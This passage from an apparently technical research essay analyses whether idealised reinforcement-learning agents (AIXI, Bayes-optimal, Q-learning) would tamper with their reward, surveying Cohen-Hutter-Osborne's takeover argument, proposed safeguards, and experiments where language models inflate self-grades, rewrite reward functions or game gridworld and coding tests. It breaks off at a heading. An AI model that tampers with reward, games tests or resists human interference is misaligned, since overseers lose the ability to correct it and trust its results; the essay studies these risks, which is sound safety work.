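The Bayes-optimal agent would try the arm if the probability that it pays were above about 0.13, where the two options are worth the same. That threshold depends on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold drops to about 0.015, and the agent with a 5% belief that the arm pays tries it straight away. An argument that a Bayes-optimal agent would surely investigate some possibility therefore needs figures for how likely the agent thinks the possibility is, how much it could gain,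 and how much it values the future. The same questions arise for Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument that advanced agents would intervene in the provision of their own reward.

### AIXI and its prior

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the best-known Bayes-optimal agent. Its prior covers every environment that a computer program could simulate, and favours simple ones:

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

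K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates ν. Ten extra bits make an environment about a thousand times less probable. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected return under this prior, updated on its observations. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all these environments with these weights, but another agent may do better in any particular environment. AIXI is uncomputable, so no physical system could implement it exactly.

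The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language (formally, the choice of universal Turing machine). This choice hardly matters for pure prediction, because someone who uses such a prior to predict a computable sequence makes a limited number of errors, and changing the language changes that limit only by a constant.

For an agent that acts, the choice of prior can matter forever. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved this with a "dogmatic" prior. They start from any computable policy, such as always pulling one lever, and add an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments while the agent follows that policy, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and this punishing environment has ten times the weight of the ordinary mixture, the agent assigns it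 a probability of about 91%. The expected return from deviating is then at most about 0.09, so the agent follows the policy for as long as it expects a return above 0.1 from doing so.

Experience can't correct the belief. As long as the agent follows the policy, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule doesn't change their relative weights. Only deviating would show which is right, and the agent won't deviate. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, an agent with a dogmatic prior about a policy that gets only every third bit right would do worse than one that guesses by tossing a coin.

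Leike and Hutter also proved that any computable policy, including one that does nothing, is nearly Bayes-optimal under some prior of this kind. Calling a policy "Bayes-optimal" without stating the prior therefore rules out very little behaviour. Leike and Hutter regard the programming languages in their proofs as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that the languages can imitate each other with short programs doesn't exclude the dogmatic ones when the policy is simple. In the example above, the dogmatic language needs at most four extra bits to imitate the ordinary one.

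I don't think the result shows that a reasonable prior would usually fail this badly. But the prior in the two-armed example is reasonable, and that agent also never finds out about the other arm.

AIXI's estimate of the return from the policy it is following converges to the true value, but its estimates for actions it never takes may stay wrong. The Bayes-optimal policy is, however, asymptotically optimal in ergodic Markov decision processes, where the agent can get from any state to any other, if the agent also looks further and further ahead as time passes.

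The prior can also cause too much exploration. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, ran approximate versions of AIXI in a 10-by-10 maze with a single dispenser of reward. When the prior assumed exactly one dispenser, the agent could stop searching after finding it. When the prior treated each square independently, the agent learned nothing about the other squares from finding the dispenser, so it kept exploring and earned less reward.

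### Exploring until something breaks

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than the Bayes-optimal policy would. Several such agents are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, at least in the weak sense that the gap between their value and the optimal value, averaged over time, goes to zero. One of them, which uses Thompson sampling, picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, then picks again. Leike and Hutter listed strong asymptotic optimality, where the gap itself goes to zero, as impossible, but an agent called Inq achieves it with ordinary discounting.

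Simpler methods have weaker guarantees. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) adds a fixed rate of random actions to Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts the values of its own actions. The resulting agent eventually comes within a margin of optimal that depends on how often it acts randomly.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that, under one assumption, this remedy eventually leaves the agent either destroyed or "incapacitated". They assume that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. Then, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either make it happen or reach a point after which it no longer has recurring opportunities to do so. They apply this result to the agent's own destruction. They call an agent that loses those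 opportunities "incapacitated" because an advanced agent in the real world that could no longer destroy itself would have lost many other abilities too.

The proof shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must run every plan infinitely often if it keeps getting the chance. Suppose the agent runs some plan exactly 20 times and then never again, though it could. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which the 21st run would bring maximal reward forever. In that environment the agent would keep passing up the best possible return, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal. The plans it must keep running include those with a small but fixed chance of destroying it, so one of them eventually will.

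A destroyed agent can still be asymptotically optimal, because the definition compares its return with the best return available *from its current position*, and a destroyed agent can't do any better than it is doing. So a guarantee of asymptotic optimality doesn't limit how much the agent can lose along the way.

Cohen and colleagues give an example of a Bayesian agent that eventually stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a prior probability of one half that it always gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9. With returns again scaled between 0 and 1, trying the second action at the first step is worth 0.5875, and never trying it is worth 0.5. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever give 1 falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so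 the agent should stop trying it. An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep checking, because the rewards of 1 might start at step one million.

They think it seems reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk isn't worth it. They propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, much as in Plaut and colleagues' work, and that eventually performs at least as well as the mentor.

### How training can produce a Bayes-optimal policy

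Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into an agent to get Bayes-optimal behaviour. In meta-training, developers draw a new task for each episode and let the agent, which has a memory, work out during the episode what kind of task it faces. If p(ν) is the share of episodes that use task ν, the average return that training tries to raise is

Σ p(ν) V(π, ν)

This is the Bayesian formula with the training distribution in place of the prior. A policy that globally optimizes this objective is therefore Bayes-optimal for the training distribution, whether or not anyone intended it to be.

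In the two-armed example, developers might train an agent in an endless series of rooms where the unknown arm pays in 5% of them. Policies that try the arm average a reward of 5.63, while policies that never try it average 6, so training favours never trying it. The trained agent therefore won't find out when it is in a room where the arm would have paid, and more training wouldn't change this. If the arm paid in 20% of the rooms, policies that try it would average 6.32, and training would favour them.

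*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks for which the Bayes-optimal solution could be calculated. In ten tasks, a network predicted the next observation, such as the result of tossing a coin with an unknown bias. In the other four, it chose between two options with unknown average payoffs. Each episode lasted 20 steps. Over ten training runs per task, the networks started out differently but converged to behaviour almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal solution.

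Mikulik and colleagues also compared what the meta-trained and Bayes-optimal agents stored in memory. To predict a biased coin, a Bayes-optimal agent needs only the number of heads and tails. They trained a second network to translate between these counts and the meta-trained agent's memory. Translating the memory into counts gave a Bayes-optimal state that produced nearly the same output. Translating the counts into memory sometimes worked less well, probably because the meta-trained agent stored heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads differently although the counts are equal. Part of this comparison is weak evidence because even untrained networks often had memory states that translated well, so the match in the agents' outputs is more convincing.

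Other experiments support the idea that exploration can come from the reward alone. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025), agents trained on a purely greedy objective still explored when the tasks had recurring structure and the agents had memory. When either was missing, they did not explore.

Mikulik and colleagues say their result depends on the network being able to represent the optimal policy and on training converging to it. Both conditions held in their small tasks, but either could fail in harder ones. The learned policy also depends on the training objective. A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes only average return, so it is indifferent between a certain return of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes changes to meta-training that produce agents sensitive to risk or to their own lack of knowledge.

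Even a perfect match with the Bayes-optimal policy wouldn't show that an agent wants reward, since a lookup table can also come close. Leike and Hutter point out that a table of AIXI's actions for the first k steps can score almost as well as AIXI. With a discount factor of 0.9, an enormous table covering 44 steps scores within 0.01 of AIXI on their scale from 0 to 1.

### When training departs from the Bayesian solution

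Training doesn't always reach the Bayes-optimal policy for the training distribution, and sometimes the policy it reaches instead is more useful. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on the same kind of regression problem as Turnbull and Simon. Each hidden list had eight numbers, and each input contained up to 16 examples. The researchers drew a fixed set of hidden lists before training and varied its size from a few to about a million.

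The memorising solution and the general one, ridge regression, are both Bayesian, but the memorising solution's prior covers only the training lists, while ridge regression's covers all possible lists. With up to about 64 training lists, the transformer matched the memorising solution and did badly on new lists. With more training lists, it began to depart from the memorising solution, which left its training loss higher than it could have been.

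Raventós and colleagues then gave the transformer more examples of each list. Below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 lists, this moved the transformer closer to the solution with the lowest training loss. Above the threshold, it moved the transformer closer to ridge regression, contrary to what one would expect. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 lists, even when trained four times as long. Weight decay lowered the threshold, and making the smaller transformer wider or deeper raised it. Doubling the length of the lists roughly doubled the threshold, although the space of possible lists grows exponentially with length.

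They concluded that Bayesian inference on the training tasks can't explain the ability to solve new ones. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reply that this depends on what one counts as the prior. In their account, training itself weighs a memorising predictor, which knows only the training tasks, against a generalising one. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising after N training steps is

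c N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

Here ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's training loss is, ΔC measures how much more complex it is, and c and α are constants fitted to the experiments. Early on, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. Later the loss term overtakes it, at

N = (ΔC / (c ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5 and adding tasks doubled ΔC and halved ΔL, the switch to memorising would come 16 times later. The formula has only three fitted constants, and it predicted transformers' outputs almost perfectly in three kinds of task.

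On this account, the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found could reflect a very long delay before networks memorise. In one of their settings, Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks drift slowly towards memorising even with many tasks, contrary to the earlier claim. But they add that the delay could become infinite if the two predictors give nearly the same outputs.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) presents evidence for two thresholds in the number of training tasks. Each task was a Markov chain, a random rule for moving among ten states, and the network had to predict the next state. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network learned to recognise the training chains before it could develop the full general method. Slowing down the general method's circuit roughly doubled this threshold, which suggests that the threshold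 depends on which of two circuits develops first. Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, the network learned the general method first but eventually memorised the chains. Above about 7,000, Gibson and colleagues expect the network to generalise indefinitely, because it lacks the capacity to store so many chains.

The threshold of 7,000 chains is an extrapolation. The time before memorising grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains, so going from 1,000 to 6,000 chains would make it about 36 times longer. A second method put the threshold near 5,000. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces part of the pattern in a model simple enough to analyse. Its loss on new tasks rose during training when there were 10 training tasks, and fell throughout when there were 100.

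These results suggest that unlimited training steps would plausibly make a network Bayes-optimal for its training tasks only if it can store those tasks. In a simplified version of Gibson and colleagues' network, removing one layer from the part that decodes stored chains cut the capacity threshold tenfold. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks penalise complexity less and memorise more. If a network gets larger while its set of tasks stays fixed, it should therefore move towards the Bayesian solution for those tasks and get worse at new ones.

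### Three sources of a prior

People who call a trained system Bayes-optimal may have any of three priors in mind. The designer's prior is the probabilities that developers would give to the environments where the system will be used. The training distribution is the mix of tasks they trained it on. The network's bias is its tendency to learn some solutions before others, which Wurgaft and colleagues model as a prior that favours simplicity.

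In the regression experiments, the designers' prior covered all possible lists, while the training distribution covered only the chosen ones. Above the threshold, the network's bias led it to the general solution the designers wanted instead of the training distribution's solution, because the general one happened to be simpler. The bias can also favour a solution nobody wanted, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' example of a simple, misaligned solution shows.

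When the designer's prior and the training distribution differ, perfect training optimizes for the training distribution. If developers expect the unknown arm to yield a reward in 30% of the rooms where they will use the agent, they should want the agent to try that arm, which would earn 6.78 on average. But if the arm yields a reward in only 5% of the simulator's rooms, a perfectly trained agent stays with the safe arm and averages 6.

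The network's bias matters most for observations that the training distribution doesn't cover. Suppose the arm never gives a reward in the simulator, but after deployment the agent sees somebody else pull it and win. That observation has zero probability under the training distribution, so Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero, and the agent's response depends on how the network happens to generalise.

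## What each limit predicts about reward tampering

An agent might also discover reward tampering, which means raising the recorded reward by interfering with the process that produces it. Researchers also call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. Suppose an agent makes one choice in each episode. It can do its task, which earns a reward of 1, or leave the task undone and press a button that sets the recorded reward to 10.

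Always pressing is the global optimum, since no other policy has a higher recorded reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) proves a general version of this. The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that a tampering action is available in every state and always gives 1, and that task actions give at most r on average, with r below 1. Tampering then beats every task action by at least 1 − r, whatever the discount factor. But this describes only the best policy, which several kinds of unlimited training never reach.

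### Whether training includes the button

Suppose engineers train an agent forever on a fixed set of logs in which the button was always available but nobody pressed it. If the agent learns to imitate the logged actions, its loss is lowest when it never presses, so it ends up doing the task. If it learns from the same logs by Q-learning with a table, the entry for the task converges to 1 and the entry for pressing keeps its starting value. The agent then does the task if that starting value is 0 but presses the button if it is 20, even though no log contains a press. If a neural network replaces the table, the estimated value of pressing depends on how the network generalises from the task.

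Q-learning with a table does learn to press the button if the agent keeps trying both actions. With a step size of 0.5 and entries that start at 0, a single press raises the button's entry to 5, while the task's entry can never exceed 1. Further presses take the button's entry to 10, so extra training only widens the gap. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that an agent that has found an easy way to hack its reward function won't be inclined to stop.

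The result can change if pressing also halts learning. The convergence theorem no longer applies, because the agent can't keep updating its entry for the button. If learning stops before the reward reaches the table, that entry stays at 0, and an agent that was pressing in 1% of episodes as exploration keeps pressing at that rate forever. If one last update happens first, the outcome depends on the step size. A step size of 0.5 raises the entry to 5, and the agent then prefers the button permanently. A step size of 0.05 raises it only to 0.5, so an agent whose entry for the task is already near 1 keeps preferring the task. Always pressing is still the global optimum, and a search that compared whole policies by their recorded reward could find it.

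If the agent trains on endless data from places where it can't reach the button, a policy that always does the task and a policy that raises the record by any available means earn the same reward. This limit therefore doesn't predict what the agent will do if it can reach the button after deployment.

A network with unlimited capacity can represent "always do the task", "always press" and "press only where the button works". Which policy it learns depends on the data and the search, so unlimited capacity alone doesn't favour doing the task or pressing the button. Extra capacity could make tampering more selective, though, because a small network might be unable to tell working buttons from broken ones.

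### Local optima with and without tampering

If a policy has a separate logit for each action, "always do the task" is not a local optimum, though training may take a very long time to leave it when button presses start out rare. It can be a local optimum if the policy has only one parameter, like that of the robot that could walk, jog or run. Suppose we replace walking with doing the task, jogging with letting go of the button early, which earns nothing, and running with holding the button down for the whole episode. Gradient ascent from any x below 1/11 then goes back to the task, however long it runs. This protects against tampering only if training starts in that range.

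A tampering action can also cause a learner to fail at its task even when the best policy completes it. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) used PPO, a common policy-gradient method, to train agents in a small grid world to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides a task reward of up to 1, the agents got a reward for relieving three simulated needs, and some of them had an extra action that reset all the needs at once. The total reward for relief can't exceed 0.75 per episode, because the needs add up to that amount at the start. On each of 200 sampled layouts, Metoyer found a solution to the task that earned more than 0.75 in total. Abandoning the task was therefore never optimal on these layouts, and the best routes Metoyer found with the reset action used it once or twice on the way to the goal.

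Agents with the reset action nevertheless learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In one configuration, agents learned the task in every run when each reset carried a penalty of 0.1, but in only 3 of 20 runs when the penalty was 0.01. The agents' policies stayed close to random, which looks more like a failure to make progress than a settled preference for tampering. Each run ended after 2 million steps, so the experiment can't show whether the agents were stuck in a local optimum or learning slowly. Either way, an agent's tampering doesn't prove that abandoning the task maximises its reward.

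### How sure a Bayesian agent needs to be

A Bayes-optimal agent can decide to press the button without ever having tried it. Suppose the agent remembers earlier episodes and discounts each later one by a factor of 0.9. Let q be its credence that the button works, and suppose one press would settle the matter. Doing the task forever is worth 10. Pressing once, then choosing the better option, is worth

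100q + 9(1 − q)

because a working button pays 10 forever, while a failed press wastes one episode. Pressing is better if q exceeds 1/91, or about 1.1%. If a failed try ends all reward, the 9 becomes 0 and the threshold rises to 10%. The threshold is also 10% if pressing halts learning in a way that leaves the agent repeating the press forever, since a broken button would then pay 0 forever.

If a failed press forfeits only one episode's reward, the threshold for a discount factor γ is (1 − γ)/(10 − γ), or about 0.11% for γ = 0.99. An agent that cares only about the current episode has γ = 0 and a threshold of 10%, so short-sightedness makes tampering less attractive but doesn't rule it out.

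A larger reward lowers the credence at which the agent would press the button. Aslanides built a maze with a tile that replaces all of the agent's later rewards with the largest number the software can safely use, about 10¹⁶. If the button gave that much reward per episode, a Bayes-optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would press it at a credence of about 1 in 10¹⁷.

| Limit | Prediction | Deciding premise |
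|---|---|---|
| Endless steps on logs without presses | Does the task if it imitates the logs; otherwise undetermined | How the method values an action that is not in the data |
| Tabular Q-learning that tries everything | Presses | The agent keeps getting new episodes and updates |
| The same, but pressing halts learning | May do either | Whether the reward for the press reaches the table, and the step size |
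| Endless data, button unreachable | Does the task in training; undetermined near a button | Situations with a reachable button are outside the support |
| Unlimited capacity | None | The data and the search decide |
| Local optimum | May do either | The starting policy, and which small changes the parameters allow |
| Global optimum | Presses | The objective counts recorded reward, and the policy can press |
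| Bayes-optimal policy, discount 0.9 | Presses if q is above 1.1%, or 10% if a failed try ends all reward | The prior and the cost of a failed try |

### Why the credence might not be tiny

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would take the possibility of tampering seriously. Cohen explains the idea with a thought experiment in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box measures without error how good the world is and displays the result as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the number.

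The number on the box and the number the agent receives are the same as long as nobody interferes. The agent could make them differ by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward rises to 1, it learns that its reward is the number it receives. The designers wanted it to improve the world, but they can't use rewards to correct it, because any reward they send also fits the hypothesis that the goal is to receive high numbers. According to the paper's abstract, "no observation can refute" that hypothesis.

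In the button case, one hypothesis is that reward comes from doing the task, and the other is that it comes from whatever is in the record. Episodes without presses fit both equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves q unchanged. If q starts at 5%, it is still 5% after a million such episodes, and the agent should press.

Cohen sets out and defends the argument's six assumptions in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

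1. A sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning, and to act rationally on that understanding.
3. It is unlikely to have a large built-in bias towards the goal its designers intended and against the goal of controlling the physical signal.
4. An experiment that separates these two goals is possible, and costs little under either of them.
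5. If no theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any game that it is possible to win.

The first four lead to experiments such as pressing the button. The other two extend the argument to a catastrophe. An agent that plans for the long term would want to keep its reward high indefinitely, so it would try to stop people from interfering and would probably succeed.

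To quantify the third assumption, suppose the agent considers only the task and record hypotheses, and that each additional bit of description halves a hypothesis's probability, as in AIXI's prior. With a discount factor of 0.9, q exceeds 1/91 only if describing the record hypothesis takes at most six bits more than describing the task hypothesis. A discount factor of 0.999 raises this limit to 13 bits, and each tenfold increase in the button's reward raises it by about three more.

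An agent could easily need more bits than that. Cohen accepts that an agent which has only seen chess boards would probably have a huge bias towards the intended goal. "The world is a chess board and winning brings reward" is much shorter than a description of Earth that includes a computer, a simulated game and the memory cell that stores the score. He replies that most economically useful work takes place in the real world, so agents that do it have to model the real world anyway, and may even start from a pretrained model of it. This makes a much smaller gap plausible for such agents, but not one as small as six bits. The argument is therefore stronger for agents with long horizons and very large possible rewards.

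One objection to the fourth assumption is that designers can make the agent lose a lot of reward if it experiments, for instance by ending all reward after a failed press. Cohen thinks designers probably can't do this for every experiment. He accepts that an agent that has stopped learning can't experiment, but expects few developers to give up continual learning.

The fifth assumption looks weaker, because failing to find an impossibility proof is only modest evidence that something is possible. It also has exceptions. Cohen has designed a short-sighted agent that works in a sealed room with its operator, and any attempt to open the room ends the episode. He thinks one could argue on theoretical grounds that such an agent couldn't intervene in its reward, but he doesn't expect most developers to go to that much trouble.

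All six assumptions are about an agent that already plans to achieve a goal it infers from its rewards, and other researchers dispute that training would produce such an agent. Cohen gives a 10% chance, deliberately set high, that every dangerously advanced agent run by careless developers would violate at least one assumption.

### Changing what the agent optimises

Tampering stops being optimal if the agent's objective no longer counts the altered record. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a method called current-reward-function optimisation. A standard agent maximises the sum over future times t of

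R(S_t; Θ_t)

where S_t is the state of the world and Θ_t is the reward function in force at that time. An agent that uses the new method instead maximises, at the time k when it chooses, the sum of

R(S_t; Θ_k)

so it judges every future state by the reward function it has now.

Suppose pressing the button replaces the reward function with one that always gives 10. Under the standard objective, those tens count as reward. The new objective uses the current function, which gives 1 to an episode if the agent did the task and 0 if it didn't, so the optimum is to do the task. Better optimisation would therefore make the agent better at the task under the new objective, but more likely to tamper under the standard one.

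This doesn't guarantee that the agent accepts corrections. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. A user corrects the function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change it by stepping on special tiles. A standard agent makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both.

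An agent that uses its current reward function behaves differently depending on how it plans. If it takes into account that a corrected function would change its later actions, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though its current function would guide all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, and it gathers diamonds once the user has corrected the function. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally plan in the second way, which fits its failure to account for how whisky affects its later actions.

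The result also requires that the reward function score only states of the world and not directly affect them. The second condition could fail if other people can inspect the function, because the agent might then change the function to persuade them that the agent will cooperate.

An agent that judges the future by its current reward function may still tamper with the function's input, for example by showing the camera a picture of a finished task. Cohen argues that Everitt and colleagues' solution to this problem works only in a known environment, and nobody can write a perfect model of the real world by hand. Cohen also thinks that tampering with the function itself is a "phantom" problem for agents that plan with a model, because agents that already know their reward function don't need to model how it could change.

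Everitt and colleagues discuss another approach, in which the agent treats what users tell it as evidence about the reward function they intended. A false report then has no value in itself, because it doesn't change the intended function. But the agent never observes the intended reward, so designers have to specify how users' reports relate to it, and the agent can't learn from experience whether they got this right. The designers therefore have to resolve the ambiguity that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe.

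### Pessimism and the Golden Handcuffs

A Bayesian agent can also avoid tampering while still maximising recorded reward, if it is pessimistic about what it doesn't know. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that collects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among those models. If a mentor, such as a human operator, might do much better, the agent sometimes lets the mentor choose.

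Suppose β is 95% and the agent has only two models, one in which the button works and one in which it doesn't. If q is between 5% and 95%, the agent considers both models. Its worst case is 9 for pressing and 10 for the task, so it does the task. If q is below 5%, it considers only the model in which the button fails, and again does the task. It presses only if q is above 95%. Pessimism therefore raises the threshold for pressing from about 1.1% to 95%, and episodes without presses can't move q up to that level.

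Cohen and Hutter prove a more general result for suitably rich sets of models. For any event in a chosen complexity class, designers can set β to make it as likely as they like that the agent will never be the first to cause the event. Designers don't need to know in advance which events are dangerous.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect more simply. All true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also includes environments that give a large negative reward, −L. For an agent that has long received good rewards, the possible loss from trying something new is much larger than the possible gain.

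To fit the button case to this scale, let the task pay 0.1 and the button 1. Suppose the agent thinks the first press will trigger a reward of −L forever with probability ε, and will otherwise work. With returns also scaled to lie between −L and 1, pressing is worth

(1 − ε) − εL

With L = 1,000, pressing the button is worse than doing the task if ε is above about 0.09%. The agent can therefore be more than 99.8% sure that the button gives reward and still not press it.

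The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the best value it can expect falls to −1 or below. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimising part of the agent is never the first to trigger a given simple event if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant. Each extra bit in K doubles the required L. If a program can easily recognise a press, a large enough L ensures that the optimiser won't press before a mentor does. The guarantee weakens each time a mentor presses.

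The agent also follows a mentor at random times to learn good strategies. In the main theorem, the chance that it starts following a mentor at step t is t^(−1/3), which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. The agent eventually matches or outperforms every mentor at almost all steps.

This changes the Bayesian prediction in the table because it changes the prior. But the exact agent is uncomputable, and nobody has yet tested the design experimentally. The agent also avoids harmless new events, including results that its mentors could never achieve. It might also build a successor without the same restrictions.

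### Tests on language models

The closest experiment to the button case let language models grade themselves. Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence news summaries. Each run used REINFORCE for 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. There were three conditions:

- **Control:** the model answered, and its reward was an external score for the answer.
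- **Honest:** the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect its reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's reward was the grade it gave itself.

Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 in the Selfgrade condition, while their external score stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Self-grades for summaries exceeded the external scores by about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, so the models were already overconfident, and linking the grade to the reward added about 0.37. For film reviews, the gap in the Selfgrade condition was only about 0.20.

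This resembles tabular learning that tries everything, because a high grade was available in every round and the models didn't have to find a rare action. But the Selfgrade reward ignored the quality of the answer, whereas the task in the button case gives a reward of 1. So the low scores don't show that the models gave up a task that was still rewarded. Tampering also didn't prevent them from doing the task, since Mistral got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

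An earlier experiment is closer to endless data with an unreachable button. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward function, which they had never had in training. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that the models did so in less than 1% of cases. Neither retraining them not to game the tasks nor training them to be harmless removed the behaviour completely. A model may therefore still press a button that was absent from its training, though the review cautions that such a series of tasks may not arise naturally.

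Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested models in text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds. In one, an agent has to water tomatoes but can use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. Without any further training, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a score of 3.41 for tomatoes it had actually watered. For Qwen3-235B-Instruct, both figures were 5.01. The prompts didn't explain the goal, so GPT-5-mini's gap doesn't show that it set out to deceive anyone. Its observed reward was also far below the global optimum of about 55.

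Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning on smaller models in other worlds. In a boat race that gives reward for crossing arrow tiles, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over one tile. This scored about 22, while completing laps could have scored about 50. The models were gaming the reward rather than tampering with it, but the result resembles the local-optimum case because they settled on the first strategy that gave reward and never tried a full lap. A small entropy bonus made no difference, and a bonus ten times larger made their outputs incoherent.

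Tests of coding agents suggest that more capable models also take such shortcuts. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass every test only by breaking a rule. According to *Signed RL Environments* (2026), frontier agents take shortcuts like these when they can, and training that rewards the shortcuts teaches agents to take them. The paper proposes calculating rewards from evidence that the agent can't write, such as signed records of the files it opened and the requests it sent. If the signing system is secure, tampering earns no reward in training, so reinforcement learning doesn't favour it. If an agent found a way to reach the signing system, the button case would apply again.

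## Which limit the argument that trained agents pursue reward needs

An agent that never tampers with its reward may still choose its actions because it expects them to bring reward. Many people have predicted that capable agents trained by reinforcement learning will choose actions this way. Turner argues against this in *Reward is not the optimization target*, where he calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. The definition covers only the agent's choices, so an agent can fit it without representing reward internally. In a 2023 note, Turner limits the essay's argument to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, such as REINFORCE and PPO.

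### Drugs on the other side of the world

Turner's example of training that would force an agent to pursue reward is value iteration, which computes the best policy from a complete description of the environment. It stores an estimated value V for every state and repeatedly updates them all:

V(s) ← max_a [ R(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

Each round carries the value of a large reward one step further back. Turner imagines an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Suppose the drug is 100 steps away and gives a single reward of 10,000, and γ is 0.99. After about 100 rounds, the drug is worth 10,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 3,660, from the agent's present state. Staying at home for a reward of 1 per step is worth only 100, so the agent goes to the drug.

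An agent that learns by trial and error has to take the drug before the drug's reward can affect what it learns. The theorems that guarantee an optimal policy assume that the agent tries everything, but trying everything would soon kill a real agent. Turner concludes that real agents won't explore wireheading either, and that the theorems don't apply to them "even in spirit".

That is true of an agent with one life in the real world, but it is too strong a claim about training in a simulator, where a new episode follows every fatal mistake. Tabular REINFORCE does reach the global optimum there if episodes have a fixed length. Value iteration doesn't need exploration at all, because it is given the rewards. Similarly, an agent that plans with an accurate model of its rewards could seek out the drug without ever having tried it. Turner accepts this for AIXI, which he calls explicitly a reward-maximiser,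 but he doubts that AIXI is the limit of any real system trained by reinforcement learning.

### Selecting for reward

In Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the robot's tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. Later the robot learns what the button does. If the robot pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again, but it has no reason to want that unless earlier training also strengthened thoughts about reward. A robot that cares about clean floors even has a reason not to press the button, because a future version that cared about the button would stop cleaning.

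The usual reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. In response, Turner points to the maze with the red exit, where selecting for reward is equally selecting for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced humans, who don't aim at it. One counterexample shows that selecting for something doesn't always produce an agent that pursues it, but it doesn't show how often selection fails to.

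This point doesn't depend on a limit, because even training on an unlimited number of mazes with red exits wouldn't favour an agent that wants reward over one that wants red objects.

### Christiano's reply

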